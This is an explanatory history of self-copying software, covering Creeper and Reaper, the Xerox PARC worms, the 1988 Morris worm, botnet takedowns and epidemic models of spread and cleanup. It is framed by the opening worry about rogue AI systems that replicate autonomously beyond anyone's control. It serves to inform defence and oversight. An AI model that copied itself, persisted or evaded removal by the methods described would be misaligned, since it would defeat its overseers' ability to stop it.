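# Worms, botnets and artificial life: what software built to persist shows about rogue AI

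## What it means for software to spread and to persist

Self-copying software makes working copies of itself without a person starting each one. People have written such programs since the early 1970s to experiment on research networks, to make money from other people's computers, and to study evolution inside a simulated machine. Some kept running for years after the police had cut off the criminals behind them. This history is relevant to a newer worry, rogue AI, which is AI safety researchers' term for an AI system that runs and acts outside the control of anyone entitled to stop it. Some of these researchers test for autonomous replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. Experience with autonomous replication by AI is recent, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from decades of experience with worms and botnets.

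### Worms, viruses and botnets

A virus, in the strict sense, is a program that spreads by attaching itself to other programs or files, and it runs when somebody runs the host program. Newspapers tend to use the word for every malicious program. A worm copies itself from one computer to another over a network or a removable drive, and needs no host program. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, distinguished the two this way because worms don't modify existing programs. He also traced both names to science fiction: "virus" to David Gerrold's novel *When Harlie Was One* (1972), and "worm" to the tapeworms in John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975).

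Either kind needs a way in. Sometimes a person opens a malicious attachment, and often the software exploits a flaw in a widely used program. The program's maker issues a correction, called a patch, to fix the flaw.

A botnet is a set of infected machines that take orders from the same operator, the person or group that controls a worm or botnet after its release. The word joins "robot" and "network", according to *Botnet*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency. Orders and updates reach the machines through a command channel, which can be as simple as a web address that every infected machine contacts from time to time. Operators use botnets to deliver more malicious software, to flood websites with traffic, or to pass their own traffic through other people's home connections.

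Worms and botnets overlap, but many cases are only one or the other. The *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report*, a guide from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes BADBOX, a botnet made up mainly of Android devices that carried the malicious software before they were sold and had not caught it from each other. The Morris worm of 1988 spread across the Internet but had "no point of control" (Orman, 2003, *The Morris Worm*). Its author could not steer it or follow its progress.

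Defenders who want to break up a botnet usually target its command channel. Infected machines typically find their operator by looking up a domain name, so whoever takes over the name receives their calls. A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive these calls in the operator's place. *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022), a training document from Shadowserver, a foundation that runs sinkholes, explains that each call carries the address of an infected machine and that Shadowserver passes the addresses on to the people responsible for the networks those machines are on.

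A takedown cuts an operator off from a botnet, but the machines may stay infected until a cleanup removes the malicious program, sometimes for years. On 30 November 2016, German prosecutors, working with police from 30 countries, took down Avalanche, a criminal service that supported twenty botnets. They seized 39 servers and blocked or sinkholed more than 800,000 domain names. According to Shadowserver, machines infected through Avalanche were still contacting sinkholes in 2022, and NCSC Ireland still had Avalanche on its list of reported infections in 2026. The August 2023 action against the Qakbot botnet included cleanup. The FBI obtained a US court order and deleted the program from victims' computers, as Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2023) recounts.

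### Three things that can persist

Security specialists usually use "persistence" in a narrow sense. MITRE D3FEND's *Persistence*, an entry in a public catalogue of security terms, defines it by techniques that keep an intruder's access to a system across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. This is persistence on a machine, where one copy survives on one computer. Hummer, a malicious program for Android phones, persisted in this way. It gained administrator rights, and the unwanted apps it installed came back when the phone's owner deleted them. But it reached phones inside apps that people installed, rather than by copying itself from phone to phone. Shadowserver's 2022 examples also include an infected phone whose connections were reaching a sinkhole, a server set up to intercept such traffic, instead of the malware's operator.

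A population of self-copying programs persists when the program survives across many machines even though people keep removing single copies. Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, did this without persisting on any one machine. Serazzi and Zanero's *Computer Virus Propagation Models* explains that the worm existed only in memory, so a restart erased it, but the server could be infected again until somebody applied a patch or blocked the route. Without orders from an operator, the worm's second version infected about 359,000 machines in roughly 14 hours, stopped spreading on a date written into its code, resumed on 1 August, and this time peaked at 275,000.

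The operator's control can also outlast both the copies and the population. Police in several countries crippled the group behind the Emotet botnet in early 2021 and redirected its victims' machines to sinkholes. Later that year, computers infected with another botnet, Trickbot, were downloading new copies of Emotet. "Persistence" may not be the right word here, since what survived was some people's ability to start again. On the Avalanche machines, by contrast, the infections remained after the operators were gone.

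Each kind of persistence needs its own remedy. A restart removes a copy held in memory, a patch stops a worm from infecting a machine, and a takedown acts against the operator. Even a thorough use of one remedy may leave the other two problems unsolved.

### The simplest model of spread and cleanup

Epidemiologists have a model for diseases such as flu, which people can catch again after they recover. They call it SIS, for susceptible, infected, susceptible. *Epidemics models in Networks* — or, in full, *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) — applies the same reasoning to computer viruses, since a cleaned machine with the same flaw can catch the same program again. For software the model reads:

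dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − cI

N is the number of machines the program could infect, and I is the number infected at a given moment. The spread rate b is the number of new infections that one infected machine would cause per day if every other machine were clean. The cleanup rate c is the share of infected machines that people clean per day. dI/dt is the speed at which I changes. The bracket (1 − I/N) is the share of machines that are clean, included because trying to infect an already infected machine adds nothing.

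Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two IBM researchers, applied this way of thinking to computer viruses in papers published in 1991 and 1993. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, 2008) gives Kephart and White's equation in nearly the form above, with b written as the spread rate per link times the average number of links per machine.

Each infected machine produces b(1 − I/N) new infections a day and is cleaned up at rate c. The bracket is never larger than 1, so if c is greater than b, machines are always cleaned up faster than they are infected, and I falls towards zero. *Steady-state analysis of networked epidemic models* (2023) confirms that the infection also dies out when b and c are equal. If b is greater than c, a small infection grows, but more and more of its attempts land on machines that are already infected. Growth stops when b(1 − I/N) = c,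 or I/N = 1 − c/b. The infection shrinks above that level and grows below it, so it returns to the same share after a disturbance.

With 1,000 machines, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1 per day, the infected share settles at 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8, or 800 machines. Those 800 would cause 400 new infections a day if every attempt reached a clean machine, but only a fifth do, so there are 80. People clean a tenth of the 800 each day, which is also 80, so the total stays the same. An infection on any single machine lasts ten days on average, but the population persists because new infections replace the ones removed. Starting from ten infected machines, the equation gives about 330 after ten days and 780 after twenty.

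If defenders then raise the cleanup rate to c = 0.6, starting from those 800 infected machines, they at first clean 480 a day while the program infects 80. About 83 infected machines remain after ten days and 8 after thirty, and the number drops below one after about 51 days. The decline slows because, once few infections are left, it depends on the small gap between 0.6 and 0.5. The result at an intermediate rate is perhaps more instructive, because with c = 0.4, four times the original effort, 200 machines stay infected indefinitely.

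White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, simulated both situations with 100 machines. When the spread rate was five times the cleanup rate, as in the first example, the number of infected machines rose and then levelled off. When it was 10% below the cleanup rate, the virus infected a handful of machines and then died out. They also had data from six years of monitoring several hundred thousand office PCs. Fewer than a tenth of the thousands of known viruses had ever turned up in a real incident. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, attributed this partly to viruses spreading too slowly to pass the threshold.

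For a while, some of the viruses that did spread behaved much as the model predicts. Stoned, which travelled on floppy disks, became more common until 1991, levelled off and then faded. It could only spread through 5.25-inch drives, and people were buying PCs with 3.5-inch ones, which lowered b in the equation. Jerusalem, which infected program files, held steady through 1991 and had almost disappeared by 1995. Windows often failed to start on a PC with such a virus, so users had to remove it whether or not they knew what it was, which raised c. White and colleagues, who made anti-virus software, concluded that such software had not driven these worldwide changes, though it worked well inside organisations that managed it centrally.

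### What the equation leaves out

The equation's biggest simplification is that it treats every infected machine as equally likely to reach every other. Real networks have hubs. Suppose one machine is linked to 100 others that have no further links. The average machine has about two links, so by Kephart and White's formula an infection dies out if its spread rate per link is less than about half the cleanup rate. Chakrabarti and colleagues derived a different threshold, one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which machines are linked. For this network the eigenvalue is 10, so the threshold is a tenth of the cleanup rate. An infection with a spread rate of 0.2 times the cleanup rate would die out according to the simple formula but could survive in practice, because the hub keeps catching it from the other machines and reinfecting them.

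The even-contact model is also hard to fit to the data. Real viruses infected a small share of computers but lasted for years. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* points out that the model can reproduce this only if the spread rate is almost exactly at the threshold, which would be an odd coincidence for one virus, let alone many.

Local contact slows the spread of a virus. People in the early 1990s mostly swapped disks within small groups, and *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* attributes the slower-than-exponential spread of real viruses to this habit. The paper also suggests that well-protected companies had so few infections because staff who found one infected machine checked its neighbours, so cleanup came in bursts instead of at a constant rate c.

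The equation also leaves out patching. It assumes a cleaned machine is as vulnerable as before, whereas a patched one leaves the vulnerable pool for good. Serazzi and Zanero think a model with lasting immunity fits many real outbreaks better. The equation also has no operator, who can change b overnight by sending an update. Infections that have lost their operator need a separate model, such as the decay curve that researchers fitted to the Conficker worm. The settling point of 1 − c/b is therefore more useful as a guide to what matters, which is whether cleanup outpaces reinfection, than as a forecast.

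### Why perfect detection is impossible and removal is not

Cleanup requires recognising the program. In the 1980s Fred Cohen, who had given the computer virus its first formal definition as a graduate student, showed that no program can always tell correctly whether another program is a virus. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued by contradiction. Suppose a detector always finishes and correctly reports whether a given program infects others. Somebody could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code, infects nothing if the verdict is "virus", and infects another program if the verdict is "not a virus". The detector is wrong in both cases, so no such detector can exist. Cohen published the work in a journal as *Computer Viruses* (1987).

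Evans reaches the same conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017) using the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Evans takes any program, blocks it from altering real files, and adds an infection step at the end. The combined program acts as a virus only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can.

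The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. Evans stresses that it leaves room for one that is right nearly all the time. Makers of anti-virus software accept some false alarms and some missed viruses, and trade one against the other. People cleaning up an outbreak rarely face the general problem, because they have a copy of the program they need to detect. Cohen noted that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, but also that a suitable virus can get around any particular scheme, so neither attackers nor defenders win permanently.

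People can also remove malware without identifying every infected file. Cohen suggested deleting every file written after the date of infection, including uninfected ones. NCSC Ireland tells people who still have doubts after a scan to reinstall the operating system. A patch also protects a machine without anyone having to identify anything on it.

Cohen raised a different difficulty about removal, one that closely resembles the epidemic threshold. If a system keeps running during cleanup, a program that has just been disinfected can catch the virus again, with the "potential for infinite tail chasing". He thought removal would probably fail without some interruption of service, unless the cleaning program spread faster than the virus. An alternative was to isolate and cure a few users at a time while everyone else kept working.

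How fast cleanup can go and who is allowed to do it depend on the program and the people around it. Each case therefore raises three questions: why somebody built the program, what kept it going, and how much time, legal authority and access to other people's computers it took to remove. What kept it going could be survival on single machines, reinfection across many, or an operator with a working command channel.

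## Creeper and the Xerox PARC worm: the first self-moving programs

In 1971 Bob Thomas, who had recently finished a doctorate at MIT, joined Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the Massachusetts company that built and ran the ARPANET. The ARPANET was a research network funded by ARPA, an agency of the US Defense Department, and it later became the core of the Internet. People already saw the use of logging in to a distant computer or fetching a file from it, but nobody knew what else the network was good for. Thomas's job was to find other uses by building things. He recalls the work in Richard Schantz's chapter of *A Culture of Innovation*, a history of BBN by people who worked there.

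### Why Thomas built Creeper

Thomas started with McROSS, an air traffic simulation that ran on several computers at once. Each computer simulated one block of airspace, and when a plane flew into another block, that block's computer took over simulating it. He then wanted to move a whole block to a different computer while the simulation kept running. That required moving a running program along with its current state, so he first tried it on a simpler program, which he named Creeper.

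Creeper started printing a text file on a console, then stopped, found another computer running TENEX (BBN's operating system for the PDP-10), opened a connection, transferred itself and started running there (Shoch and Hupp, 1982, *The "Worm" Programs*). Thomas wanted a printout with no missing or repeated characters, so Creeper had to carry the file and a record of how much it had printed. Once this worked, he built the technique into McROSS. He also altered Creeper, as a hack, to move endlessly among the ARPANET's PDP-10s, picking each destination at random.

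This first Creeper ran on one machine at a time and removed itself from each machine it left (Kopriva, *50 years of malware?*, 2021). Because it didn't copy itself, it wasn't quite a worm. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson, better known for inventing network email, wrote a version that sometimes copied itself. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), he couldn't recall exactly why copying had seemed interesting. He thought he had imagined a program that is analysing data, finds there is more data elsewhere, and splits off a second copy to deal with it.

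### Reaper

Copies like these would normally stop when they finished their work, but Tomlinson saw that a program with a bug might fail to detect that it had already visited a data set, and so jump from site to site and copy itself forever. He said this possibility led him to write Reaper, which moved through the network, looked for copies of Creeper and logged them out. Later in the same interview he said his motive was purely the satisfaction of having done it, though both explanations could be true.

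Reaper also had to detect when it had finished. Tomlinson said it could keep track of the computers it visited, which was easy with only about 28, unless part of the network became disconnected. One tour isn't strictly enough, because a copy of Creeper could jump to a machine that Reaper had just checked. Cohen worried about much the same problem in the 1980s, but it doesn't seem to have mattered here. Thomas remembered that Reaper never failed once Tomlinson had debugged it, because Creeper never had any defences.

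When the interviewer asked whether something like Reaper could clear today's malware off the Internet, Tomlinson thought about it for 45 seconds and decided it wasn't practical. But others later released programs to remove other programs, as in the Mirai case.

### What people recorded at the time

The best contemporary source is BBN's final report to ARPA, Sutherland and Thomas (1974), *Natural Communication with Computers*. It describes Creeper in two short paragraphs, as a demonstration that a running program and its open files could move between computers without disturbing the task. Sutherland and Thomas concluded more generally that a process "can have an existence independent of a particular machine". They valued this for sharing work between computers and for keeping a service going when one fails. They also saw a security problem, since a computer that accepts a travelling program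 needs a way to check whose it is. The two paragraphs don't mention copying, Reaper or a taunting message.

Creeper is now best known for its message, which supposedly read "I'm the creeper: catch me if you can". Thomas mentions only "a text file" in his account. When the OSnews interviewer quoted the message in a question, Tomlinson answered the rest of the question without confirming or denying it. Kopriva, who went back to the sources because he was tired of seeing the legend repeated unchecked, kept the word "supposedly". The file must have contained something, so the message may well be genuine, but there is little evidence for it.

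Some accounts date Creeper's first run to 16 March 1971. This is very unlikely, because Sutherland and Thomas date their research from July of that year, and Thomas built McROSS before Creeper. Tomlinson gave the figure of 28 machines as an upper limit, based on the number of ARPANET sites running TENEX "at the time". Only four TENEX computers were on the network when the research began, so an early Creeper would have had few machines to move between.

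The two men also differed on what Creeper was for. Tomlinson described it as a demonstration of RSEXEC, BBN software that let a program pack itself up and restart on another computer. Thomas connected it with McROSS, and his 1974 report supports this. Schantz dates the start of the RSEXEC project to 1972, so Tomlinson may have been remembering his own, later version.

Tomlinson said that Creeper caused no problems on any machine, and that BBN ran it only a few times, mostly on its own computers for debugging. The operators of the other machines were collaborators who had agreed to install RSEXEC. Tomlinson disliked the word "infected" and compared Creeper to an allergy test rather than a common cold. None of this supports the story, popular by the 1980s, that Creeper overran a company's computers until somebody wrote Reaper to save them.

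### A program for idle computers

Tomlinson said little came of the idea of moving programs to wherever there was spare capacity, because it soon became simpler to buy another computer or move the data. But John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, had a building full of computers with spare capacity. They first described their experiments in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (1980) and published the full paper in 1982.

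PARC had more than 100 Altos, single-user computers joined by a local network. *Worms and Distributed Computations* (Cox, 2008) explains that an Alto had enough memory to run only one program at a time, so a machine was either in use or entirely free. At night many of them ran nothing but a memory test. Shoch and Hupp thought of these machines as one large computer with a hundred processors and no work to do. They imagined what one researcher called a "vampire program", which would spread through the building at night and retreat in the morning to one or two machines, taking its unfinished results with it.

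They took the name "worm" from the tapeworm that the characters in Brunner's novel could not kill. They used the word a little differently from how people use it today, calling the whole computation the worm and the part running on each machine a segment.

A worm grew one segment at a time. A segment queried other machines to find an idle one, starting from its own network number and working upwards. The memory test was set up to reply that the machine was idle. The segment then requested that the machine restart over the network, using the ordinary procedure but with the segment as the source of the new program. The machine received a copy of the program, including its current data, and began looking for the next machine. An Alto couldn't be forced to restart from the network, so a worm couldn't take a machine from somebody who was using it.

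Every segment kept a list of all the others and regularly sent each one its status. If a segment was silent for long enough, the rest treated it as failed, removed it from their lists and selected one segment to find a replacement. Status updates among n segments take n(n − 1) messages per round, so three segments send 6 and a hundred would send 9,900. Many of the worms needed only three or four machines to survive the loss of one, and the method worked well at that size.

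A PARC worm was supposed to stay at a number of machines its programmers chose, whereas the size of an infection in the epidemic model is not set in advance. Each segment carried this target, and copying was meant to stop when the worm reached it. The danger was that the segments would miscount how many machines the worm was running on.

Shoch and Hupp also had to persuade their colleagues to lend their machines. People often left a disk spinning in an idle Alto, and writing on it would have been "a profoundly antisocial act". So none of the worm programs included the software needed to use a local disk. Users could take their machines back at any time by restarting them, and the worm would find another.

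### What the worms did

The first, the Existential worm, only kept itself running and sometimes displayed a short message. Users reclaimed their machines too rarely to give the repair procedure a proper test, so Shoch and Hupp added a timer that made each segment quit after a random interval. The Billboard worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building for people arriving at work.

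The alarm clock worm was more demanding, because a user's wake-up call had to go through even if a machine failed. Every segment held the full list of calls. Before placing a call, a segment notified the others. It then rang the user's telephone through a server meant for outgoing terminal connections and sent them a message to delete the entry.

In the remaining two applications, a central machine coordinated the work and the worm's segments carried it out. For animation, the central machine sent out the positions of objects, and the segments computed finished frames in parallel. Shoch and Hupp tried this with a walk through a cave and some bouncing cubes. The other application tested the network. They knew that certain pairs of Altos had trouble communicating, but starting a test program by hand on every machine would have been tedious. A three-segment worm loaded the program onto as many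 as 120 machines, which then exchanged messages and reported the errors. At the end, each machine waited a roughly random time before restarting, because 120 simultaneous requests could have overwhelmed the server that supplied the memory test.

### The night the worm went wrong

Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines to test the control mechanism. In the morning they found dozens of Altos that had apparently crashed. If somebody restarted the memory test on one, the test ran briefly and the machine reported itself idle. The worm then loaded its program, and the machine crashed again. Each crash left the worm a segment short, so it kept looking for more machines.

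They never established the cause. They guessed that one copy of the program had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that its startup code no longer ran properly. Each new segment would then crash before it could join the worm, and the segments still running would keep trying to replace it. Nobody could tell which machines were running those segments. The building was large, and some of the possible machines were in rooms that were locked that morning.

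They had worried vaguely about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They used a separate control program to send a command over the network for every running worm to stop, whatever else it was doing, and all worm activity ceased.

The stop message didn't repair the 100 crashed Altos around the building. A crashed Alto ran no program that could respond to network messages, so somebody had to restart each one in person. A restart was enough because the worm had written nothing to disk.

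### Controlling growth

Shoch and Hupp called controlling growth the biggest problem in managing a worm. Part of the problem was deciding how soon to give up on a segment that had stopped responding. A worm that reacted too quickly would replace a segment after a single lost message, and then have one too many if the old segment was still running. Some of the slower worms never reached full strength, and some died out because they couldn't replace lost segments in time.

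Network faults could also make a worm grow without any error in the program. Shoch and Hupp give the example of a two-segment worm with one segment at each end of a cable. If somebody disconnects the device joining the two halves of the cable, each segment treats the other as dead and starts a replacement on another machine. When the connection comes back, there are two worms occupying four machines. A link that works in only one direction can have a similar effect, because one machine detects no problem while the other looks for a replacement.

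Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that kept having trouble receiving reports was programmed to shut down, on the assumption that the fault was its own. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop a worm that grew past set limits. It also kept a log so they could work out afterwards what had gone wrong. After the test period the worms ran without fault until somebody deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month. But Shoch and Hupp wrote that they did not yet fully understand the runaway growth, and they regarded stable control as an open research problem.

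### Why removal was easy

The PARC worm had many of the features that make later cases alarming. It copied itself, replaced lost copies and, on one night, spread in a way the researchers had not intended and could not trace. It was still easy to stop, mostly because one organisation owned the machines, which were in one building on a network that the researchers could reach with a single message. The users had also agreed to the experiment and had no reason to obstruct the cleanup. Creeper ran under similar conditions, although its network crossed the country. The operators were partners, and BBN maintained the operating system on every machine it could visit.

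The stop message also mattered, and it worked because Shoch and Hupp had built it in before they ran the worm. Without it, they would have had to search the building for the worm as it moved between computers. Police later used the same basic approach against Emotet and PlugX, sending a remote command to remove them, but on other people's computers.

Shoch and Hupp may also have been a little lucky. If their guess about the cause is right, the corruption damaged the startup code but not the part that obeyed the stop message. If it had damaged both, somebody would have had to get into the locked rooms to stop the machines there.

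## The Morris worm of 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm on the Internet, which then consisted of about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, companies and government sites. Like the Xerox worm, Morris's worm copied itself more than its author had intended. But the owners of the machines hadn't agreed to an experiment, and Morris hadn't built in a way to stop the worm.

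The worm could run on two types of computer, both running Berkeley-derived versions of the Unix operating system. It got in by exploiting flaws in two network services, guessing weak passwords, or using the lists many computers kept of other machines whose users could log in without a password. Each copy found its next targets in the files and settings of the machine it was running on.

### The first night

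Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis were on a team at MIT that analyzed the worm. Their paper *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) reports that Cornell's mail logs show tests of one attack from 19 October, and either the launch or another test at 5:01 p.m. on 2 November. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in the criminal case, *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to disguise its origin, so the 5:01 entry may record a last test rather than the launch.

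Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, pieced together the next few days from emails and postings. In *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991), he warns that some times are approximate because clocks had drifted and machines had crashed. By 6:30 p.m. Eastern time, an infected machine in Pittsburgh had passed the worm to the RAND Corporation. The worm was at Stanford by 9:00 and at Berkeley by 10:04, where two people soon noticed an unusual load on a machine. It reached the University of Utah at 11:49. Within an hour, about 100 programs were waiting for the processor on a machine there that normally had fewer than ten waiting at night. Princeton's main computer crashed shortly after midnight.

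A group at the MIT Media Lab noticed strange programs running and killed them, and everything seemed normal. They went out for dinner and ice cream before they figured out that more copies were arriving through the mail system.

The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), the record of a US government meeting held six days after the release, reports that by 1 a.m. the worm had infected more than 15 machines on the ARPANET, then part of the Internet. By 4 a.m. it had infected about 1,000, and the overloaded network was slowing its spread.

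Peter Yee, a Berkeley student who also worked for NASA, posted a warning to a mailing list at about 2:30 a.m. Morris had realised the worm was out of control and phoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. An hour after Yee's warning, Sudduth sent the same list an anonymous message that gave three steps for stopping the worm and ended with the hope that it was all a hoax. The message was delayed because one of the computers that should have relayed it was off the network. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001), an administrator had shut it down to contain the worm. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay at about 26 hours, but the timestamps they reproduce show the message reaching MIT on Saturday morning, 50 hours after Sudduth sent it.

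### Thursday and Friday

Just before 6 a.m. on Thursday, Keith Bostic at Berkeley sent out a patch for the flaw in the mail service. Spafford didn't see it at first because Purdue's machines were too overloaded for him to read his mail. He thought they had a familiar hardware fault and asked for a restart. At 8:18 he read Bostic's message and forwarded it to more than 30 administrators, most of whom hadn't heard of the worm.

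The patch closed only one of the worm's ways in. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California had disconnected from the network overnight. Its staff patched one machine and reconnected it as a test, and the worm infected it again. Purdue was also reinfected after patching on Thursday afternoon, and Spafford posted a warning that the mail patch wasn't enough. People at Berkeley and MIT had known this for more than 12 hours but hadn't announced it.

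Several people worked out the second flaw independently that day, but the news spread slowly. Edward Wang at Berkeley understood it by 8:07 a.m., but his colleagues didn't read his email for over 12 hours. Two programmers at Purdue found it at about 6 p.m., but a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the university. An hour later, Bill Sommerfeld at MIT reproduced the attack and telephoned Berkeley. Bostic sent patches for both flaws at 7:19 p.m., but the network corrupted them, and many sites didn't receive good copies until Friday.

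Meanwhile the MIT and Berkeley teams were decompiling the worm, turning its machine code back into code a programmer can read, to learn whether it had altered any files or would do something worse later. MIT also ran a copy on a few machines behind a filter and watched what it attacked. After the MIT group persuaded a wary person on the phone at Berkeley that they weren't the attackers, the two teams exchanged their work shortly before 6 a.m. on Friday. Both finished that morning and found no code for destroying data or launching a delayed attack.

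By Friday evening the worm was mostly gone. Traffic was close to normal by Tuesday 8 November, although some sites stayed disconnected for more than three weeks because they weren't sure their machines were safe. Monitors recorded the last attempted infection in early December.

### Why machines filled with copies

Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing, so he tried to limit it to one copy on each machine. A new copy tried to contact any copy already running there. If the other copy replied, one of the two, picked at random, was supposed to quit.

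A defender could exploit this check by running a harmless fake that always replied, which would make real copies quit. The Second Circuit says that Morris worried about this and made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got such a reply. The people who studied the code instead describe a one-in-seven chance that a new copy would never check. Under either rule, a fake would have stopped about six copies in seven.

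The same rule meant that real copies piled up. A machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempted infections from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m., or about 30 an hour. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 of the new copies, or one in seven, would have skipped the check and kept running, whereas a check that always worked would have left only one copy.

Morris had expected restarts to keep the number of copies down. According to the court, people typically shut down a machine once every week or two, which removed every copy on it. If a copy had arrived once a day and one in seven had stayed, a machine restarted every two weeks would have collected only 14/7 = 2 extra copies. At 30 arrivals an hour, it would collect two in 28 minutes.

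Duplicates also produced more duplicates. Suppose the worm has already infected every vulnerable machine, and each copy successfully reinfects seven machines an hour. On average, one of those seven new copies never quits. Each copy therefore adds one permanent copy to the network every hour, so the average number per machine doubles hourly, from 1 to 64 in six hours. If all 64 are computing at once and the processor divides its time equally, a one-minute job takes 65 minutes. These rates are only an illustration, and real copies slept part of the time. But Orman writes that a machine could be running a hundred or more copies, and the load at Utah rose faster than in this example.

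The check had other faults too. Eichin and Rochlis found that if several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds, only one would listen for later arrivals, and the rest could run indefinitely. The check could also time out on a slow machine, so the overload made the check less reliable, which added to the overload. Even a copy that was due to quit first spent time collecting addresses and guessing passwords. Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload. Nobody seems to have measured how much each fault contributed, but together they exposed the worm by slowing computers enough for people to notice.

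### What removed it

The worm ran from memory and deleted its files from the disk, so restarting a machine removed every copy on it. But the machine still had the same flaws, and its neighbours were still infected. At 30 attempts an hour, the next attempt would typically come within about two minutes. Copies kept a list of machines they had already infected, but any copy that had been running for more than 12 hours cleared its list and could attack the same machines again.

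At the MIT Statistics Center, the worm got into one workstation through a guest account with a weak password and spread to every machine there. The staff couldn't get rid of it because the machines kept reinfecting each other, as in the epidemic model but on a small scale.

Disconnecting a site from the network worked, but it also cut the staff off from news and patches. Turning off only the mail service was worse, because the worm had other ways in and the mail carried the instructions for stopping it. Patching either flaw, or making users choose better passwords, helped only when combined with the other fixes.

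Two simpler measures blocked all the routes at once, because whichever way the worm got in, it had to build its main program on the new machine using software tools already there. Bostic had suggested on Thursday morning that administrators rename those tools, which was effective but a nuisance for programmers. That evening Purdue confirmed an easier method, creating an empty directory with a name the worm needed for its own file. After either change, restarting a machine cleaned it, and it stayed clean.

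Livermore's staff disconnected the laboratory from the Internet, installed the fixes, restarted the internal networks by noon local time on Thursday, and reconnected to the Internet on Friday.

The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory provided some evidence of how quickly this worked elsewhere. Late on Thursday, its staff connected a specially protected machine to the network, hoping to catch a copy for study. They waited about 25 hours, but the Chicago machine had logged an attempt every two minutes that morning. The comparison is rough because the two machines were on different parts of the network.

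Most sites recovered within days, partly because the worm had destroyed no data and left nothing on disk that would restart it. No operator was sending out new versions to get around the patches. Perhaps most importantly, many of the people running the infected machines were experts who had the source code of their operating systems and knew whom to call. Participants in the National Computer Security Center meeting credited this "old boy network" with the recovery, rather than any government body.

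Sites outside that circle had a harder time. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert on site, received conflicting advice, and got its first patch on Thursday evening. The Ballistic Research Laboratory estimated that it spent 500 hours of work on the incident, although the worm had attacked only one or two of its machines. The court put the cost per site at anywhere from $200 to more than $53,000.

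### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Accounts of the worm often say that it infected 6,000 computers, or 10% of the Internet. The number originated on Thursday evening, when a Boston television crew interviewed James Bruce, MIT's vice president for information systems, and Jeff Schiller, who managed the campus network. They said that the Internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's 2,000. Eichin and Rochlis, who were at MIT when this happened, call the 10% "a pure guess", though one that seemed reasonable at the time. Reporters applied the 10% to the whole Internet and got 6,000. Some explained the calculation, while others wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. The 60,000 was also an estimate, which Mark Lottor had presented at an engineering meeting in October.

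Nobody had good reason to expect MIT's infection rate to apply elsewhere. At SRI, a research institute in California, staff shut down more than 120 machines and found that between a third and a half had the worm. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 infection attempts in 12 hours, but none of the targeted machines were vulnerable.

Later estimates don't agree either. In his 1991 report, Spafford wrote that the worm had affected less than 5% of the machines, or fewer than 3,000. His 2003 paper, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000. Orman, also in 2003, put it at 5% or more. None of these estimates came from a count. Orman points out that individual sites fixed their own machines and nobody systematically mapped the worm's progress. For the same reason, nobody knows which of its methods of entry infected the most machines. "A few thousand" is probably as precise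 as the evidence allows, and 6,000 is better read as a high estimate than as a total.

### What Morris intended

Morris never explained himself in public, so Spafford (1989) tried to infer his intent from the code. *The Internet Worm* notes that the worm contained nothing meant to damage a computer, though somebody with Morris's ability could easily have added code to do so. Spafford concluded that Morris probably hadn't intended to destroy data. But the worm also contained nothing to stop it from spreading, it took steps to avoid detection, and starting it required a complicated set of instructions. Spafford therefore thought it unlikely that Morris had started it by accident or meant it to stay small.

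Spafford refused to infer a motive. Others had suggested that the worm was a failed experiment, a demonstration of poor security, or unconscious revenge on Morris's father, who was chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center. Spafford called this speculation and was puzzled that so many people claimed to know Morris's intentions from his program's behavior.

The part of the worm that fetched its files had room for 20 but used only three, so Morris may have been planning a larger version. The worm was also supposed to send a small message to a computer at Berkeley from time to time, but a programming error prevented this. It remains unclear whether Morris wanted to track the worm or to throw suspicion on Berkeley. Eichin and Rochlis noticed that he had left meaningful names on the parts of the program, which made it easier for them to understand. They thought this gave some support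 to the idea that he had released it too early.

Cornell held its own inquiry. As Spafford summarises it, the provost's report named Morris as the worm's author and called his actions unethical and against university policy. It said that, given his experience, he should have known they were wrong. It recommended a punishment that wouldn't ruin his career, and Cornell suspended him for at least a year. Spafford says the report also described comments in Morris's code that suggested "even more sinister possibilities", but he doesn't quote the comments. When Morris applied to return several years later, Cornell refused.

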